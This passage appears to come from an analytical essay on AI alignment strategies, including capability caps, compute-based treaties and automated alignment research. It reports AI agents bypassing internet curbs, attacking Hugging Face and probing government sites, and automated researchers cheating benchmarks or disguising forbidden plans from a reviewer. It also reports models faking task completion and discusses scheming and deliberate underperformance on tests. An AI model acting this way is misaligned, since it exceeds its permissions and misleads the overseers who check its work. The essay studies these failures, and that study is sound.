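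Soares says that success with natural abstractions would solve a large part of the problem, but he doubts that concepts are natural in the way the plan requires. He rates success as slightly less likely than interpretability advancing far enough for people to understand and aim one of the first AGIs, and he considers both very unlikely. He hadn't yet written up his reasons, so this verdict deserves less weight than his objections to ELK. One commenter offered a reason for doubt. Two minds might share a concept but store it in different formats, and many formats could be equally natural. Researchers who knew that a system must have the concept of diamond might therefore still not know what to look for.

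### Extending a goal as concepts change

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem with Rebecca Gorman, starts with the case where a system's improved picture of the world separates two things it had treated as one. The old goal doesn't specify which of the two it refers to. Armstrong wants to update the goal at the same time as the picture, so that every gain in capability immediately brings a change in alignment. He calls this concept extrapolation.

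He and his colleagues tested the idea with images of faces that had words written on them. In the labelled images, the expression and the word always agreed, so a classifier could score perfectly by using either. The algorithm then received unlabelled images in which they could disagree, such as a smiling face with "SAD" across it. It had to detect that either feature could explain the labels and produce a separate candidate classifier for each. The equivalent in CoinRun would be an agent that saw a coin in the middle of a level and identified both the coin and the wall as possible reasons for its earlier reward.

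A system with several candidates could then act cautiously enough to do acceptably under all of them, ask a person which one is right, or discard those that amount to tampering with its own reward. These options only work if one of the candidates is close to what people wanted. Armstrong called the results on faces a bit simplistic, though he believed in 2022 that they were the best anyone had.

Soares wrote that work on this kind of splitting might help with the central problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, but the details impressed him less. He described the aim as getting alignment to generalize when capabilities do, and the method as getting image classifiers to ask for labels when the data is ambiguous. He thought the work was worth doing and would be embarrassing not to try. But he thought it would help only once somebody could get a highly capable system to pursue a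 chosen concept at all, and he didn't see how it would help anyone do that.

Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly tried to play down the asking. He said the main task was to generate good candidates, and he thought almost nobody had done useful work on it. That correction is fair, and generating candidates is the part of the plan that an ontology shift would test. With the faces, the researchers knew that the two features were expression and word, so they could tell when the algorithm had found both. After a transition, the developers may not know what the old goal has split into, and they would then have no list to check the candidates against.

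## Keeping systems below a capability threshold

A capability cap doesn't require a system's values to be readable or dependable, which is what interpretability and corrigibility research try to achieve. If nobody builds a system whose capabilities generalize far beyond its training, it doesn't matter whether its learned values would have generalized too. The strategy therefore survives for as long as someone can enforce the cap on every developer.

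Where to set the cap depends on the capability level at which the transition begins and on the threshold, which may be higher. A cap below the first level prevents the transition. A cap between the two is riskier because it allows a system whose values might fail, although people could still switch it off. Nobody knows where either level is, so a sensible cap leaves a margin, which shrinks if capabilities keep rising under the cap.

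To enforce a capability cap, people would have to measure capability, or a proxy for it, well enough to define the limit. They would have to restrict something developers can't do without and verify that rivals were also complying. They would also have to agree on the conditions for lifting the cap, or it would probably end when one party lost patience.

### Compute, autonomy or breadth

The easiest quantity to limit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate the total before they start, and large totals require thousands of expensive chips that are hard to hide. But limiting compute only indirectly limits capability, because two systems trained with the same amount can have very different abilities.

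A cap on autonomy would instead limit what a system may do without a person's approval, such as running for days, using the internet or starting copies of itself. This keeps the system more useful. But the system may already have dangerous abilities, and one above the threshold could presumably get around an outside limit. Weaker systems sometimes do this already. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot.

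Limits on autonomy could delay the transition if they interrupted the loop Byrnes describes, for instance by erasing a system's notes after every task. However, he expects people to let systems run the loop unchecked.

The remaining option is to limit breadth, by building many systems that each do one kind of work.

### Separate services instead of a general system

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. He points out that this picture began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He starts instead from how people develop and use AI systems. Research and development produces systems that perform tasks, and over time these could automate more and more human work, perhaps all of it.

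Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose here as "general" does in AGI. A collection of services could cover every task without any one of them being a general agent. People could still build agents, but as products for particular purposes.

If keeping systems narrow worked, people could have most of the benefits of general intelligence without any single system that could take a sharp left turn. A narrow service might learn the wrong goal and still do little damage, like the CoinRun agent, which could only run and jump.

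Soares replies that the separate services will be too weak to matter if they leave out whatever makes intelligence powerful, and that otherwise at least one of them will contain enough general intelligence to recreate the whole alignment problem within that service. For example, a service that plans biology experiments has to reason about causes, work around obstacles and notice when its assumptions are wrong to be much good at it, and none of those skills is specific to biology.

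The strength of the dilemma depends on whether intelligence has the fairly simple core that Yudkowsky describes. If hard research needs that core, the range of capability between a useless service and a dangerous one is narrow. If many specialized skills can do the same work, that range could be wide, and Soares gives no independent evidence that it is narrow.

Frontier companies have mostly built broad models, which makes Drexler's arrangement harder to reach. Experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that narrow training does not turn a broad model into a narrow one.

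Drexler's model also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the dilemma. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later retrospective, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and says that these services can include AI research. Such a system could improve itself even if every service in it were narrow. An inspector who examined the services one at a time might pass them all and miss the transition in the system as a whole.

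### How long a fixed compute cap lasts

Suppose a law forbids training runs of more than C operations, but better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what C × gᵗ operations would have achieved with the original methods. This product, called effective compute, keeps growing even though the law caps C.

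Effective compute reaches ten times the cap when gᵗ = 10, which takes 1/log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly improvement, g | Time to a tenfold gain | Gain after two years | Gain after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 9 | 243 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 36 | about 7,800 |
| 16 | 10 months | 256 | about 1 million |
| 60 | 7 months | 3,600 | about 780 million |

A cap with a hundredfold margin lasts about four years at g = 3 and little more than one year at g = 60, twice as long as a cap with a tenfold margin. Regulators could keep effective compute constant by dividing the cap by g every year, but they would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers.

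The lowest rate, 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Later training adds further gains, so 3 is probably too low for overall progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates g at 6. It puts results from 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, measures how capability rises with compute among models trained by the same recipe, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their estimates ranged from 1 to 50. At g = 1 a fixed cap would never weaken, and at g = 50 it would weaken almost as fast as in the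 bottom row of the table.

The same analysis gives a rough estimate of how much a freeze on training compute would slow progress. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so a freeze might cut the pace by a little under half. But their range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so a freeze could remove as much as four-fifths of yearly progress or as little as a tenth.

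The two highest rates are from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of about a dozen capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that one unusual model can easily skew a line. The post also gives a personal estimate of about 20, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2 and 200.

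A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought even the moderate figures were somewhat too high, because developers increasingly tailor their models to benchmarks and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. But the commenter agreed that 3× per year was too low.

The figures of 16 and 60 measure catching up, or how quickly developers come to need fewer resources to match a capability that another model already has. Developers can speed this up by training a small model on a larger one's output. Under a cap, they could do this with the large models that already exist, but once they had matched those models, they would have nothing stronger to copy. The high rates therefore apply to how fast capped developers could reach the existing frontier. Going beyond it depends on progress at the frontier itself,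 which is harder to measure and may be slower.

A cap could change g as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is generally true, limiting compute would also slow the discovery of better methods. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Software might then improve so quickly by itself that hardware limits would make no difference.

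According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training data might account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of that progress by nearly a factor of ten. A government that wanted to hold g down would have to restrict work on data as well as on algorithms.

### Gains that a training cap doesn't count

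A trained model can become more capable without further training. Its users can write better prompts, connect it to tools, give it longer to think or run many copies at once. It can also keep notes and learn from them. None of this changes the model's weights, so it doesn't count toward the limit on training.

This gap is serious because the transition might happen through this kind of learning outside gradient descent. A cap on training can prevent that only by keeping models too weak to learn much on their own.

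*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments halt training before anyone has a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could do much of the work of AI development. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control what people run as well as what they train. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether an existing model is working on something forbidden.

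As of August 2025, they thought the models in use weren't obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much through ordinary operation. That judgement now looks out of date. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026), Reuters reported Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The work is supervised, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share may not be reliable. But a cap adopted now would probably have to include limits on use from the start.

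### Whether anyone can locate the threshold

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Developers could test models after training and stop making them more capable once they reach a chosen score. The best-known candidate for this score is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours.

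Suppose governments agreed to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, and regulators would be unable to measure reliably how close it was to the limit throughout that period. METR can add longer tasks, but timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive.

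Forecasts don't reliably show when systems will cross a threshold. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. They extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. It typically detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. A sudden transition might be over before such a method detected it, though a gradual one would leave enough time.

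Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't be enough to locate the threshold, because whether people can still correct a failure also depends on how well they secure their computers and how quickly they notice trouble. A system that understood what the tests were for might also perform badly on them deliberately. Developers can't safely find the threshold by increasing capabilities until something goes wrong, since they might not be able to correct that failure. In practice, the limit has to be a cautious guess.

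### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a detailed international agreement that would write such a guess into law. It would stop progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. A technical body would carry out inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to those vetoes.

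The main limits are on training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers declare the run, get inspectors' approval and use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is deliberately low. Developers used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level where they expect danger with current methods, to leave some margin in case methods improve. The rule for older models is stricter because many of them are already public. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them greatly. The treaty could exempt things like medical technology and self-driving cars, so it also includes a little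 of Drexler's approach.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run would be impractically slow on a group of chips small enough to go undeclared.

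Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so this would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. New chips would be fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones and ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

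The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, including research on training data and on more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

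Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would have had years of success, experts would agree that their methods work, and a single internationally monitored project would do the development. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

### Objections to the treaty

Most people will dislike the research ban, and Scher and colleagues don't like it either. They included it because it is the only part of the treaty that acts on g in the effective-compute formula. If the ban reduced g from 6 to 1.5, the time to a tenfold gain would rise from 1.3 years to 5.7. Without the ban, the rule about 16 chips would soon stop making sense. After two years at g = 3, the unmonitored chips could do in less than three months what used to take them two years. At g = 16, they could do it in three days.

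The ban is also the hardest part to verify, because developing a new method might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. One discovery of that size, made in secret, would use up most of a tenfold margin. Another worry is training spread over many small groups of chips, which MIRI revisited in an April 2026 post about catching such operations during a pause.

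The treaty leaves the world's chips in place, so a country could leave the agreement and start training immediately. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the legal limit, in about 12 days. Destroying the chips would make a violation much slower and easier to spot. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because of the benefits of existing AI, and rely on monitoring and the threat of force instead.

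The inspection rules would also initially let the United States and China block inspections of themselves. A country suspected of cheating must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the executive council approves the inspection by consensus, and the council starts with those two countries as its only members. Each could still watch the other through its own intelligence services and the permanent monitoring of declared sites. But surprise inspections are meant to find hidden sites, and these are the two countries most able to build them.

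Others will worry about giving governments the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is far off would be accepting surveillance now to guard against a distant danger.

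Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to sign such an agreement doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. They also argue that a pause by a smaller group of countries wouldn't be enough. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the rule elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

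### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AI companies will sometimes pause training. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published by OpenAI, the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

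OpenAI paused training again in September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

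OpenAI probably gave something up by pausing, and the pauses are better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But each came after an incident or a bad test result. OpenAI decided when to stop and would decide when to start again, and none of the pauses set a level of capability it wouldn't exceed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include something closer to a cap, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This exempts the company when the race is close, which is when a cap would be most useful, though the exemption is understandable because a pause by one company does little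 if another is about to build the same thing.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators. ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company adopted a limit on capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

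Governments also preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord includes internal controls and an external auditor, but it is not legally enforceable (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). If a capability limit were ever adopted, auditors already working inside the companies might be able to verify compliance.

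The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further exchanges, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). This resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues recommend. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his national intelligence director, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Neither government has yet proposed a limit on training.

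### If nobody uses the time

Soares expected little from political solutions in 2022, three years before his colleagues at MIRI published their treaty. He thought the chance of getting the leading companies to agree not to race had passed in about 2015. Even if an alliance formed, its leaders would have to tell good plans from bad ones, and he doubted that officials could. Meanwhile, the cost of building an unaligned AGI would keep falling.

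A capability cap doesn't make learned values more likely to last through the transition. If people lift the cap before they know how to make those values last, they face the same danger later. The delay would still be worth something, since everyone would gain those extra years. But lowering the risk permanently requires either keeping the cap permanently or doing alignment research good enough to justify lifting it.

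A badly managed cap could even leave people worse off. If it lasted five years while training methods became three times as efficient each year and companies kept building data centres for permitted uses, developers could train with 243 times the original effective compute when it ended, even if they used no more chips. If they used all the chips they had by then, the increase could perhaps be thousands of times. Capabilities could then cross the threshold in a single jump, rather than through a gradual transition that might have given some warning. The treaty's limits on research and chip production would reduce this danger, as would raising the cap in small steps, with time to examine the systems built at each one.

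## Using weaker systems to solve alignment first

A pre-threshold system might be able to do much of the alignment research that would justify lifting a capability cap. Developers could then run many copies of it day and night and get through far more work than the few people in the field can.

Under this plan, developers first build a system that is good at research but below the threshold. It proposes alignment methods, runs experiments and writes up the results. People check the work, and developers apply whatever holds up to the next, more capable system before anyone crosses the threshold. That system may then help align its successor.

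The research might produce an interpretability tool that can follow a concept through an ontology shift, or a way of training corrigibility that lasts. The plan survives only if the research produces something of this kind, and that depends on three premises:

- A system good enough for the research is still below the threshold.
- People can tell whether the research is right.
- There is enough time to finish it.

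### From Leike's proposal to Carlsmith's

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed the plan in a 2022 essay. He borrowed the idea of a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product worth releasing. His equivalent was an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. OpenAI's alignment plan, published the same year, added that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it.

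In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, long before anyone could tell whether the plan would work.

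Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems help developers build even better ones. In the other, AI systems that are safe to use help people make the next systems safe, judge how dangerous they are, and hold them back if necessary. He thinks disaster is likely if the first loop runs on fast AI labour while the second still depends on slow, scarce human labour, at least if alignment is hard and nobody restrains capabilities.

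He therefore wants to find a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which systems can greatly improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Developers would stay in that range as long as possible and do an enormous amount of safety work.

In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith's goal is a system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that aligning such a system can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. So if people could eventually align a superintelligence unaided, they could also do it with AI help, and that help might be enough even if they would fail without it. This is a good argument for trying the plan first, provided that a failed attempt leaves people able to try something else.

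### Whether a good enough researcher is still below the threshold

Carlsmith expects that any system able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. An escaped system would eventually need such research to make sure that the more capable systems it built pursued its goals. If he is right, someone will probably have an AI that can do this research for at least a short time before losing control. We can't tell from his argument how long that period would be, and it could be several years or a week.

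People can also widen the gap by improving computer security and monitoring, which would keep a given system correctable for longer. AI could help with both.

Byrnes objects that the AI systems most useful for alignment research will be dangerous ones. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he accepts that AI tools might make human alignment researchers, say, 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain, or replacing the researchers altogether, would require a system that runs the whole learning loop without people, and he expects that process to put the system's learned values under strain. He calls it "a chicken-and-egg error" to plan on having such a system work out how to make systems like it safe.

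But his objection is about the transition rather than the threshold in the premise. In a gradual transition, a system might run the whole loop and still be weak enough to switch off. Developers could continue the plan with that system, but they could no longer assume it was trying to help.

Byrnes cites a 2023 debate between Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which Soares argued that open-ended progress leads a system to rethink itself. For this reason, Soares thought that training a system to do research that really advanced a field would make it dangerous. He expected it to start trying to gain resources and keep itself running before it had properly absorbed the safety training. Karnofsky, who wrote up the exchange, considered this possible but much less likely than Soares did, at least for some ways of training the system.

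Carlsmith's arguments support Karnofsky's side. Alignment research has a long-term aim, but no single system working on it needs one. Developers could divide the research into short tasks and reward each step. A system that runs interpretability experiments also may not need to know much about its own situation, and without long-term goals and situational awareness it couldn't be deceptively aligned. He adds that if serious science always produced scheming (covert efforts to gain power), there would be a sharp limit on the science that non-scheming systems could do. Systems now complete research tasks that take people days, so developers can begin to look for that limit. Soares could fairly reply that none of this work is yet the kind he meant.

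If the available systems scheme, Carlsmith would still consider using them temporarily under tight restrictions, mainly to find out how to stop the scheming. He calls the idea scary and would look for another plan first. A scheming system might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, so people would have to catch deliberate deception as well as mistakes.

### Whether people can check the work

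Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to judge research. The first is to see whether a number improves. The second, used in most sciences, is to test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. The third is to think and argue about the ideas, which is the only option for what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, and people's record there is much weaker.

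Alignment research includes all three. Developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, and they can test a probe on a model with a planted goal. But they have to rely mostly on argument to judge whether results from today's models will hold for a system above the threshold, because they can't safely run the experiment.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's judgement of the conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the system's help. If a method of checking works on known results, people have a little more reason to trust it on open questions. He admits that such tests are harder to build for the conceptual questions where people most need them.

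Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that checking AI systems' work could fail even if no system is scheming. A system trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, which leaves the mistakes they miss. Some of these will be mistakes no person would make. For instance, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers could easily fix that, but they may not think to look for it.

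A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose the case for deploying a new system rests on 20 results, all of which must be right, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If reviewers catch and correct 80% of the errors, each result has a 1% chance of still being wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If reviewers can't see any of the errors, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

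| Errors caught and corrected | All 20 results right | All 100 results right, if there are 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |

The last column matters because automated researchers can produce far more results than people can. A longer argument needs better reviewers to be as reliable as a short one, but the reviewers will have less time for each result.

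These figures assume that errors are independent, that reviewers are equally likely to catch each one, and that corrections don't introduce new errors. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because copies of one system share the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, shared mistakes would raise the chance that all 20 results are right. If a single shared flaw made either all of them wrong or none of them, that chance would be 95% even without review.

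Shared mistakes are harmful when several results are meant to support the same conclusion. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system isn't scheming, and each would wrongly clear a scheming system half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten would clear a scheming system only about once in a thousand times. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong theory would make every study clear the system. The chance of a false all-clear is then at least 10%, about a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of misjudgement could make a safety case catastrophically wrong even if every study in it is sound by its own standards.

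Most sciences correct bad judgements through further research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. An alignment researcher who wrongly concludes that a system above the threshold is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train systems on research tasks that people can check, then rely on good work generalizing to tasks that people can't, but the plan would then depend on another uncertain kind of generalization. Developers could also use scalable oversight, which splits a hard judgement into easier parts, perhaps by having two systems debate it in front of a person. Some of the parts would still be matters of opinion, and no existing method properly recombines parts whose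 errors are correlated.

### Whether there is enough time

METR's time horizon gives a crude idea of the schedule. Suppose a system can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, and this task length doubles every four months. Alignment research might need a system that can complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. Reaching that length would take about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), or about 13.5 months.

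The answer is about 10 months if the task length doubles every three months, and nearly two years if it doubles every seven. The calculation assumes a steady trend and an accurate starting point, but METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A system that succeeds half the time on well-defined month-long tasks might still be a poor researcher, since much of research is deciding which task to do.

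The plan needs enough time between the arrival of a system that is a good researcher and the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold comes when systems can do year-long projects of 2,000 hours. If the length of the projects they can do doubles every four months, people would have about 14 months after the first month-long projects. If AI research by AI systems cut the doubling time to two months, they would have about seven. In that time they would have to collect training examples for a young field, build tools, run the experiments, check everything and apply the results.

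Carlsmith takes these practical problems seriously and says he has no clever answer to them. He wants developers to hold capabilities back even if they build a successful automated researcher, because doing alignment research frantically during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project mostly from Anthropic, is the most direct test so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, they picked a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights and had teams of five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for a training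 method that would reduce the problem.

Each of the five automated researchers read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The researchers shared their results with each other, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

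The score for each problem came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. An improvement from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

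For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than no training in almost all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the automated researchers had only one benchmark to optimize, the results didn't generalize, much as the CoinRun agent didn't learn to seek the coin when every training level put it in the same place.

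Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison wasn't fair. The people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150. But the automated researchers cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150.

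Another experiment is closer to the plan, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 didn't align the model from scratch, because the early version had already had some alignment-relevant training, and the score covers only these ten problems.

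The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others they made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught produced a method they reported, but they warn that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The reviewer that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so author and reviewer might share a blind spot.

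### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

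The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results fits Carlsmith's distinction between kinds of research, though two cases can't establish a general rule. The model did well when it had a score to show which ideas worked and badly when it had to judge for itself. This also fits Byrnes's account. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could generate ideas and build on earlier ones, but they relied on benchmarks chosen by people to select the good ones, as AlphaZero relied on the chess simulator. So the experiment contradicts the idea that AI can only be a minor aid to alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that a system can do without outside evaluation.

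The companies' own figures suggest rapid progress under supervision. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, published by Help Net Security the same month, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

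Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index covers AI research in general, so most of the increase could be in capabilities work. Leading a project under supervision also doesn't mean the results were right.

Bowkis and colleagues cite less encouraging figures. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors, and people can currently catch this behavior fairly easily. But an unsolved research problem may also be impossible as stated, and a reviewer wouldn't know whether it was.

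### Known failures and the one that matters

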